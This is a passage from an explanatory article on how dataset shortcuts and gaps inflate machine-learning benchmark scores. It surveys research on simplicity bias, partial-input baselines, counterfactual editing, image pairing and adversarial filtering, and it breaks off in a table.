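The rule we want may not be the best predictor on the dataset distribution, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. In the example above, the complex rule still needs 0.02 extra bits per label. Suppose a third rule removes that excess by using each example's source to adjust its prediction, and that it takes 40,000 bits to describe. The combined description of rule and labels becomes shorter with the third rule than with the complex rule after 30,000 / 0.02 = 1,500,000 examples. The rule we want would then give the shortest description only between 100,000 and 1.5 million examples. Marty and colleagues describe a similar range, below which the learner relies on a simple shortcut and above which it relies on features tied to its training environments.

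They tested both limits with a variant of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in artificial colours. The task was to classify each digit as below five or at least five. For the lower limit, the digit's shape always predicted the label, but its colour did so only 75% of the time. Small networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

To test the upper limit, the researchers made shape predict the correct label only 85% of the time and made colour useless on its own. What each colour meant depended on which of two environments the image came from, and a watermark on each image revealed its environment. A network that memorised all 100 watermark patterns could combine them with colour to score above 85%. As the training set grew, the networks relied more on shape at first, then less as they switched to the watermarks. After that, extra data made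 them less reliable on images without the familiar watermarks, even though their scores on a random split would have kept improving.

To predict when these switches would happen, Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits each rule takes to describe. They trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the extra prediction errors (in bits) that the networks made before learning it. A rule counts as simple on this measure if a network can learn it from few examples, so it is unsurprising that networks trained on little data use the simple rule. But this definition alone doesn't determine when they will switch. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colours less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second, as the formula implies.

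This is good evidence for the formula in a very controlled setting. The networks had only two hidden layers. The theory assumes that a learner uses one kind of feature at a time, but in the experiments, networks near a crossover point used a mixture of kinds and switched gradually. Marty and colleagues expect more blending on real tasks, where many features each predict part of the label.

### Complications

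Simplicity bias also partly explains why neural networks generalise at all. Without it, they might just memorise their training examples. The bias causes trouble only when the simplest rule that fits the training data is not the one we want.

Paren trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons, a plainer kind of network, on artificial features with precisely controlled difficulty and reliability. The transformers had the stronger simplicity bias. They coped better with noisy labels than the perceptrons did, but they struggled to learn complex features that predicted the label very well, even with a lot of data. The perceptrons were better at learning complex features as the dataset grew.

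Paren also found that, for a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could lower its final accuracy, because it learned more slowly. The effect was weaker but still present when the number of steps grew with the dataset. The compression account omits this effect because it compares the description lengths of finished rules and assumes that training will find the shortest. In practice, training may end before the network learns that rule.

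In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the balance of the training data by changing the share of examples in which this shortcut gave the right answer, then tested the networks on examples in which it was always wrong. They counted a run as a success if the network classified all 2,048 test examples correctly at any check during training.

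| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

As we would expect from the compression account, the one-layer networks succeeded less often as counterexamples became rarer. The two-layer networks succeeded more often. Chou and Hoang suggest that these networks first learned the shortcut, and the examples it got right then had almost no further effect on training. The remaining tenth, whose influence on the weights was about 17 times as large, pushed the networks towards the true rule. A one-layer network may lack the capacity to build the true rule alongside the shortcut. The measurements fit this explanation, but Chou and Hoang have not tested it by intervening in training.

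The two-layer networks that failed on balanced data had not found the true rule. The shortcut had not misled them, since it was no better than guessing on that data. On an easier version of the task, with smaller numbers, the same design succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data. The advantage of extra layers was less consistent than the effect of imbalance, and on one of the four main tasks a one-layer network did better than every two-layer one. When the researchers strengthened a standard penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer runs with 90% imbalance reached a perfect score, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to near the shortcut's performance.

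Chou and Hoang's result therefore gives some reason to doubt that a more balanced dataset always makes the true rule easier to learn. The result does not apply to a complete gap, because at least a tenth of the examples in each of their training sets contradicted the shortcut, and their proposed mechanism depends on the shortcut's errors on those examples.

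## How are gaps found, and how much do they inflate scores?

Shah and colleagues could tell which half of an image their networks relied on because they had built the images and knew that either half was enough. For an ordinary dataset, nobody has a list of the possible shortcuts. One way to look for them is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives too little of each example to do the task properly. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, a researcher deletes part of the input from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. If the task requires the deleted part, the new model should do no better than guessing.

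A random split puts the same gaps in the training and test sets, so a pattern the baseline learns in training will still hold in the test set and raise its score.

### Guessing the label from one sentence

The best-known results come from SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with so few entailment examples about cats. Its task is called natural language inference, and the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true (labelled neutral) and one definitely false. Whether "the pets are sitting on a couch" is true depends on the photo, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label.

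In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

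In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone, and it reached 69.0% accuracy. They tried the same method on nine other datasets. On six of the ten, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, it gave every example the same label.

They also counted how often particular words occurred with each label in SNLI. Of 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% were in contradictions, as were 84% of 49 uses of "cat" and all 52 uses of "Nobody". Gururangan and colleagues think these patterns come from habits that helped the workers write quickly. Most captions describe an activity, so a worker could contradict almost any of them by saying the person was asleep. Many of the photos show dogs, so mentioning a cat was an easy way to write something false.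 The instructions may also have contributed, since their example of an entailed hypothesis mentioned "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment.

But even the five words most strongly associated with contradiction each appear in at most 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses, so the baseline reaches 67% by combining many weak clues. One is length, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short.

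To see how much these clues helped ordinary models, Gururangan and colleagues called a test example easy if their baseline got it right and hard otherwise. They then trained three leading models of the time on complete sentence pairs. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones.

We can use these figures for a rough estimate of the overstatement. Suppose the target distribution consists of pairs in which the hypothesis gives no clue to the label. The baseline would get about a third of them right by luck, so hard examples would make up two thirds of the target, compared with one third of SNLI. If the model's error rates on easy and hard examples stayed the same, the formula for the overstatement would give

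(0.67 − 0.33) × (0.273 − 0.066) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. The same calculation for MultiNLI gives about 5 points. The error rates might well change, though. Without the clues, the model would lose hints that help it on easy examples, but it would also lose hints that mislead it on hard ones, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It is in any case much smaller than the 33 points by which the baseline beats the most common label, because a model that reads both sentences can get many of the easy examples right without the clues.

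A high baseline score does not always come from an artifact. In one dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, the task is to decide whether people and things in a sentence have certain properties. Without the premise, their baseline correctly labelled "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false. These answers rely on knowledge about the world, which would be just as useful on examples from elsewhere.

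### Training on the test set

For questions about pictures or videos, the partial-input baseline is often a "blind" test, in which researchers give an existing model only the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that this measures what the model already knows and misses patterns it could learn from the benchmark's own questions. They look for these patterns in the test set itself because many visual benchmarks have no training set.

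Their Test-set Stress-Test randomly divides the questions into five parts (folds). A seven-billion-parameter language model trains on the questions, answer options and correct answers from four folds, without any images, and then answers the questions in the fifth. After five rounds, every question has an answer from a model that did not train on it. The score for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gives the correct option, and the score for a numerical question depends on how close the answer is. Brown and colleagues then subtract the model's score before this training (its zero-shot score) to isolate what it learned from the benchmark.

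| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding.) The two benchmarks with large gains build their questions from templates. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, and the answer to its counting questions is "2" more than half the time. Other questions ask for the size of an object such as a dishwasher, which is easy to guess because dishwashers are all about the same size. CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one.

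MMMU tests knowledge of many academic subjects with questions that do not follow templates. The text-only model learned almost nothing from them, yet GPT-4o, a much stronger model, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied mostly on knowledge from its original training. A blind test and a stress test can therefore give different results. Before training, the text-only model scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) and on MMStar (24.2), a benchmark of questions selected to require the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

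The random folds could inflate these gains. VSI-Bench asks several questions about each scene, so a model might learn something about a room from one fold and use it to answer questions in another. Brown and colleagues checked this by keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied across scenes. They also trained a random forest, a simpler model, on hand-made features such as the average size of each type of object. Its score fell further, from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because it did worse on questions about the order in which objects appear.

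The results also depend on the scoring rule. If we measure how often the model's first choice is correct, the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. The gain on CV-Bench varied from about 13 to 18 points when the researchers repeated the training or changed the folds.

A more basic objection is that the text-only model trains on the benchmark's correct answers, which a model taking the test would never see. Brown and colleagues accept this and describe their method as a check for benchmark designers, not a measure of ordinary performance. But a model can learn the same patterns without access to the test set. The researchers generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different scenes, and trained a video model on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. When they hid the videos, its score still rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9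 to 44.7. Someone who saw only the first result might think the model had become much better at understanding space.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) found an even more extreme case in ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on the public training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal systems in their comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had the X-rays but had not trained on thousands of questions written in the same way.

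### When each label has its own source

Gaps can also arise when examples with different labels come from different sources or are processed differently. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, examined a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays, each labelled as normal or pneumonia. They trained a classifier only on properties of the image files, such as width, height, file size and compression settings, without giving it any pixels from the X-rays.

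The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the official training set, but 0.496 when it was trained on that set and tested on the official test set. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on pneumonia cases and the accuracy on normal ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

The near-perfect score means that the training set's X-ray files were stored or processed in systematically different ways for sick and healthy children. The set has almost no healthy X-rays with the file properties typical of pneumonia cases, and almost no pneumonia X-rays with the properties typical of healthy ones. The published information about the dataset does not explain why, or why the test set is different. Vangala and colleagues confirmed that the two sets differ by using another classifier, which could often identify whether a normal X-ray came from the training set or the test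 set.

Some researchers have combined all the images and divided them again at random. About nine tenths of the combined images come from the original training set, so file properties would also predict the label for most of the new test set. Two published studies that combined the images reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, while a network trained by Vangala and colleagues reached 85.8% on the official test set. The studies used different models and procedures, so we can't treat the difference as a measure of inflation. The file-only result also doesn't prove that any image network uses this shortcut, because these networks receive pixels, not file sizes. However, compression and resizing can leave traces in the pixels.

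The cause is clearer in ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which many classifiers score above 98%. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, notes that all 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from other outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The two groups use different subject labels, so a classifier given only the subject label gets every article right, with an F1 score of 1.

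Verma then looked for clues in the articles themselves. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set. When Verma removed the name and the duplicates, the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words.

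The remaining signal was mostly house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the other websites. Cleaning the text can't fix this, because the collection contains no false articles from Reuters and no true ones from the flagged outlets. A rule that recognises the publisher would therefore score as well as one that recognises falsehood, and it is far easier to learn.

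To separate the two rules, Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others, which is one of several alternatives to a random split. The best word-based classifier's F1 score fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that fall occurred because F1 depends on the share of fake articles, which was only 12% in the new test set, compared with 46% in the random split. With the share restored to 46%, the score was 0.943. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, did better than the word-based classifier on the random split, scoring 0.999, but worse on the new subjects, scoring 0.689 after the same adjustment.

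Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by professional fact-checkers. None was as accurate as a rule that calls every statement true. This is strong evidence that the classifiers had not learned to recognise falsehood in general, though the change of format probably contributed to their low accuracy, since the statements average 18 words and the training articles average 415.

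### Finding out whether a model uses the shortcut

A successful partial-input baseline proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model with the full input uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compared two versions of RoBERTa on SNLI. The version given both sentences scored 91%, and the version given only the hypothesis scored 70%.

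They then chose examples that were probably easy to guess, because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled them correctly. For 300 of these, they kept the hypothesis but rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the new one put her in the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give both versions the same label.

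The model that saw both sentences was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The average of 73% shows that the model usually took the premise into account, but it is 18 points below the model's ordinary score. Some of this drop may be because the edited examples are harder. The title's "they don't" is too strong, and Srikanth and Rudinger themselves conclude that the model overcomes the artifacts in many cases but not all.

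Whether a model uses a shortcut can depend on whether its training data contained that shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and must identify the step that went wrong. This should require comparing steps. For example, an agent's claim that a book is ready to be moved is a mistake only because an earlier step shows that the agent never found the book. But in 311 records from one agent, a simple classifier that read each step on its own found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole record, found it 58.8% of the time.

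An even simpler shortcut was to choose the last step with any written reasoning. This was almost always right because the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors artificially, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 records. Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning with plausible text and retested several models. GPT-4.1 and another model, neither of which had trained on the benchmark, lost at most 9 points. Models fine-tuned on its labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 points. Nobody could have detected this problem from the original scores alone, since a model that really compared the steps could also have scored close to 100%.

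In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a similar intervention on systems that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that saw only the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal systems. The researchers then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. A system that always read the X-rays accurately would change every answer it had got right.

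One of the two low-scoring systems changed none of its answers, because it answered yes to everything. The other changed 15%, but it changed almost as many when the correct answer was the same for both X-rays. The remaining three systems changed about half. They were clearly using the X-rays, but many of their correct answers did not depend on what the X-ray showed.

### What a low score can miss

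A partial-input baseline that does no better than guessing is weak evidence that a dataset is sound. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding meaningless code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. The combination determined the label. With code word A in the premise, for instance, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Each code word appeared equally often with every label, so neither sentence's code word predicted the label on its own. A model that saw both could predict it without understanding either sentence. Likewise, in the pictures of stars and moons, neither a shape's height nor its distance from the left edge predicted the label alone, but the two together did.

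Feng and colleagues found a natural example of this problem in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, its score rose to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the added noun was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two. But people in photo captions often smile at the camera, so in SNLI the word suggests that nobody is crying.

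We could test for other kinds of shortcut by adding a second word from the premise, the premise's length, or its first verb, but Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every kind. The result also depends on the model, because a baseline may fail to learn a pattern that a stronger model would find. Brown and colleagues therefore treat a small gain in their stress test as a lower limit on what a model could learn without the images.

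Some gaps leave no pattern that a baseline could detect. The IMDb collection, for example, has no five- or six-star reviews, but this doesn't necessarily make any part of the remaining reviews a better clue to their labels. A partial-input baseline could score no better than chance on such a dataset even if a model could still do badly on lukewarm reviews.

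## Why not fill the gaps?

Gardner and colleagues think that collecting every kind of case a dataset leaves out would be ideal but is probably impossible for language, which can vary in too many ways at once. If the dataset had no gaps, a random split would train and test the model on every kind of case.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a review classifier must handle 30 yes-or-no properties of a review, such as whether it contains a negation, is sarcastic or compares the film with a book. If each property can occur with or without the others, there are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations. The 50,000 IMDb reviews could include fewer than one in 21,000 of these. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers 65 cents for each review they rewrote for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. At that rate, one review for each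 combination would cost about $700 million, and adding a 31st property would double the cost.

Even enormous datasets lack many combinations of just two properties. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Most possible pairs never occurred, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing.

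A test set doesn't need every combination, though. With 10,000 random draws from the target distribution, an evaluator could estimate the target error precisely, however many combinations exist. Those draws are hard to make. The evaluator needs either a source that already produces every kind of case in the right proportions, or a list of the relevant properties so that collectors can look for whatever is missing, and nobody has such a list for language.

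### More data from the same process

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model to show why a larger sample doesn't help. For example, "amazing" might appear equally often in the positive and negative reviews from some source, perhaps because many of the negative ones are sarcastic. A collector draws reviews from this source and, whenever a negative review contains "amazing", rejects it with probability r and draws again.

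Half the draws that contain "amazing" are positive, and the collector keeps them all. The other half are negative, and the collector keeps a share 1 − r of them. Among the reviews with "amazing" that end up in the dataset, the share of positive ones is therefore

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 50% if the collector never rejects anything, 67% if r is one half, and 100% if r is one. The number of reviews does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them in the same way does not change the bias. Real collectors don't literally draw and reject, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues offer the model only as a first approximation of how human habits affect a dataset.

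A larger sample does make a small bias easier to detect. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences are in positive reviews, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is the distance from 50% in standard deviations. (The variance of p̂ is the ordinary binomial p(1 − p)/n. The formula for it printed in the paper has an extra square, but the test itself is correct.) Someone who tests thousands of words will find some large values by chance, so the threshold has to be strict. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, a 1% chance of any false alarm requires a z of about 5.

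Suppose the collector is almost fair and rejects only 4% of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". Then 1/(2 − 0.04) is 51.0%.

| Occurrences of the word | Expected share in positive reviews | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 51.0% | 0.5 |
| 6,000 | 51.0% | 1.6 |
| 60,000 | 51.0% | 5.0 |
| 600,000 | 51.0% | 15.8 |

A statistically significant clue can still be unimportant. A rule that relied on this one word would be right only 51% of the time when the word appeared. Weak clues are more useful together, and a majority vote among 101 independent clues of this strength would be right about 58% of the time.

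When Gardner, Merrill and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, adjusted for its three labels, they found far more biased words than earlier studies had listed. Besides obvious ones such as "nobody", they found "for" and "to", which are signs of a neutral pair, and "there" and "near", which are signs of entailment. To see whether a model had learned these associations, they gave single words to ALBERT, a compact language model trained on SNLI. On average, the model's probability for entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 words least tied to it. The differences for contradiction and neutral were 12.5 and 7.9 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

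### Competency problems

The calculation assumes that, at the source, the word "amazing" on its own tells us nothing about the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues call a task a competency problem if this holds for every feature. With two labels, each feature must occur with each label exactly half the time. They argue that complex language understanding is a competency problem, because a competent reader works out the meaning from how the words combine.

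This is a very strong assumption. People write "amazing" more often when they liked a film, however the reviews were collected. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues accept that a system for sorting real reviews should use this pattern, and object only when the aim is to test understanding of language. So the definition is best read as a choice of target distribution, like the decision to negate half the reviews in the earlier example. It also depends on what counts as a feature; they mostly use single words and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

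### More annotators and more sources

Even if one annotator's habits bias a dataset, the habits of many might cancel out. Suppose one annotator avoids "amazing" in negative reviews and another avoids it in positive ones, each with the same r. Among reviews containing the word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r) for the first annotator and (1 − r)/(2 − r) for the second. The average of the two shares is one half.

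Adding annotators cancels out only the habits that differ between people. Everyone who wrote for SNLI read the same instructions, with the same examples about animals and the outdoors, so more workers would not cancel a bias they all share. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues therefore expect more annotators to reduce the problem but not solve it, though they did not test this intuition.

Adding a new source of data can even introduce a shortcut. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second hospital and trained the networks again. They divided the test patients from both hospitals into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and recorded the lowest accuracy in any group. This accuracy fell in 47 of 108 combinations of disease and hospitals, even though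 the added data came from one of the hospitals in the test.

The likely reason is that the disease was more common at one hospital than at the other, so the network could use the hospital as a clue, as the earlier pneumonia classifier did. Hospitals are easy to recognise from their images. A network that saw only 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each image could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whose hospital suggested the right answer and fell for the others.

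Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding X-rays, mostly of patients without the disease, until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases, but the balanced mixture beat a single hospital's data in only 33 of them. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the results worse 26 times, probably because it left less data. Worst-group accuracy is a strict measure, and it can fall while average accuracy rises. It is the relevant measure here because the average can hide poor accuracy on a group that falls in a gap.

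### Editing the training examples

A more targeted approach is to change only the parts of an existing example that determine its label. Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to make negative IMDb reviews positive, and positive ones negative, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a film's "worst ever scenes" to its "wildest" and its rating from three stars to eight. Each review took about five minutes to revise.

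They compared models trained on 3,400 unedited reviews with models trained on about 1,700 reviews plus their edited versions. The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here assigns a weight to each word.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, unedited only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
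| SVM, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, unedited only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The edits lowered scores on ordinary IMDb reviews by one or two points, as we would expect if they had removed a shortcut that works there. They raised scores on text from other websites in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model. The models trained without edits would have scored higher on a random split of IMDb.

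The SVM's word weights suggest why this works. When trained on the original reviews, it treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data these words appeared with both labels, and the SVM stopped relying on them.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues analyse such edits with their rejection model. Take a word that an edit leaves in place, and let s be the probability that the edit changes the label. In the original data, a share 1/(2 − r) of the examples with the word are positive. After editing, the positive examples are the positive ones whose label stayed the same and the negative ones whose label changed, so the share is

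(1 − s)/(2 − r) + s(1 − r)/(2 − r) = (1 − rs)/(2 − r)

If r is one half, the original share is 67%. Edits that never change the label leave the share at 67%. Edits that always change the label give 33%, which is an equal bias in the opposite direction, and edits that change it half the time give 50%.

Their Proposition 1 also covers edits that add or remove the word. They prove that the edited examples are free of bias in only three situations: the original data had no bias, every edit reverses whether the word is present, or s is one half. The second is absurd for language, since an editor would have to insert every missing word. The proof assumes that the features, the changes to them and the changes of label are independent, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues concede human edits can't achieve. As a guideline, they suggest changing the label about half the time and continuing to check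 the edited data for biased words.

Two sets of edits that researchers had written for testing fit the guideline. In BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the median s across words was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable bias. In IMDb, the median was 1, and the edited reviews looked as biased as the originals. But always changing the label does no harm if the edited examples are added to the originals. The shares of 67% and 33% then average 50%, which is why the SVM stopped associating "horror" with either label.

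The evidence is weaker for SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues also edited premises and hypotheses from this dataset, giving 8,300 pairs in total. A model trained only on the hypotheses from these pairs had 44.0% accuracy on ordinary SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one trained only on the hypotheses from 8,300 unedited pairs, so the edits had removed many of the clues. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that RoBERTa trained on the same edited data did no better on the more varied MultiNLI than RoBERTa trained on equally many ordinary SNLI pairs.

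They also tested the models on pairs with the phrase "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. The model trained with edits did worse than one trained on ordinary pairs, and even worse than one trained on just the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. Huang and colleagues suspect that workers often made contradictions by adding a negation, and that these edits strengthened an existing artifact.

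Edited data is also less varied, because each edit repeats most of an existing example. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. A model may therefore learn more from a new example than from an edit that costs the same. MultiNLI is an imperfect test of this, because some of SNLI's clues also work there, so a model that had stopped relying on them would score little better for it. The negation test does not have this problem.

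Later work tries to correct both weaknesses by having language models write the edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes to film reviews, which gave more varied text and in some settings worked better than human edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) deals with models that judge the quality of answers. It warns that when a language model rewrites an answer to improve it in one respect, other features may change too. To address this, it adds pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties.

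### Pairing each question with a second image

Photographs are harder to edit than text, so in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) searched for new photographs instead. VQA is a dataset of questions about photographs, and many of its answers are easy to guess. For questions that begin "Do you see a", always answering yes scores 87%, because people rarely asked about things that weren't there. For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model given only the question can't tell the two photographs apart, so it must get at least one answer wrong.

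The accuracy of a question-only model fell from 48.2% on the original dataset to 41.4% on the balanced one. The best model that also used the images fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Training it on a balanced set the same size as the original training set recovered 1.9 of those 6.2 points, and training it on the full balanced set, about twice as large, recovered another 3.1. The question-only model scored well above the 24.0% achieved by always giving the most common answer, so the balanced dataset still contained clues.

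For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second image. Sometimes the object was so small that similar photographs didn't include it. In other cases the missing answer was rare in the world as well as in the dataset. One question asked for the colour of a banana, and every banana in the 24 photographs was yellow. The questions left unpaired are therefore often the easiest to answer by guessing. Goyal and colleagues think a longer search would find more pairs but never all of them.

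### Removing the easy examples

The opposite approach is to delete examples that are too easy to guess. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several well-known datasets. It does not require anyone to name an artifact in advance. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset (a tenth, for SNLI), then set that part aside.
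2. Use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one portion and let it predict the labels of the other.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, and repeat from step 3 until few predictable examples remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

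Filtering reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. When Le Bras and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on filtered data, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% on the original test set after training on 92,000 randomly chosen examples.

The 30-point fall doesn't measure how much the original score overstated RoBERTa's ability, because the filter used RoBERTa's own representation of the examples to delete the ones whose labels were easiest to predict. That made a low score almost guaranteed. Some of the deleted examples were probably easy rather than biased, a possibility Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

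Better evidence comes from models trained on filtered data and tested on other datasets. HANS is a collection of sentence pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest entailment. When RoBERTa was trained on a filtered third of SNLI instead of all of it, its scores on the three kinds of misleading pair in HANS rose from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. Training on a random third gave lower scores than training on the full dataset for all three kinds. On other tests of inference, filtering mostly made little difference.

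For images, the loss of data outweighed the benefit of filtering. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that are unusually hard for image classifiers. A leading classifier got 10.4% of them right after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on everything.

Deleting examples can make a rare kind of case a larger share of the dataset, but it can't add a kind that is missing. If 4% of the reviews are negated, a filter that deletes nine tenths of the plain reviews and none of the negated ones raises the negated share to 29%. But Gardner, Merrill and colleagues point out that when a word almost always appears with one label, as "nobody" does in SNLI, filtering may delete nearly every example that contains it, which replaces the old artifact with a new gap.

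### A lost battle?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call the effort a lost battle. They first argue that balancing single words leaves pairs of words unbalanced, as in this tiny dataset.

| | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | positive |
| Training | very bad | negative |
| Training | not good | negative |
| Training | not bad | positive |
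| Test | not very good | negative |
| Test | good | positive |

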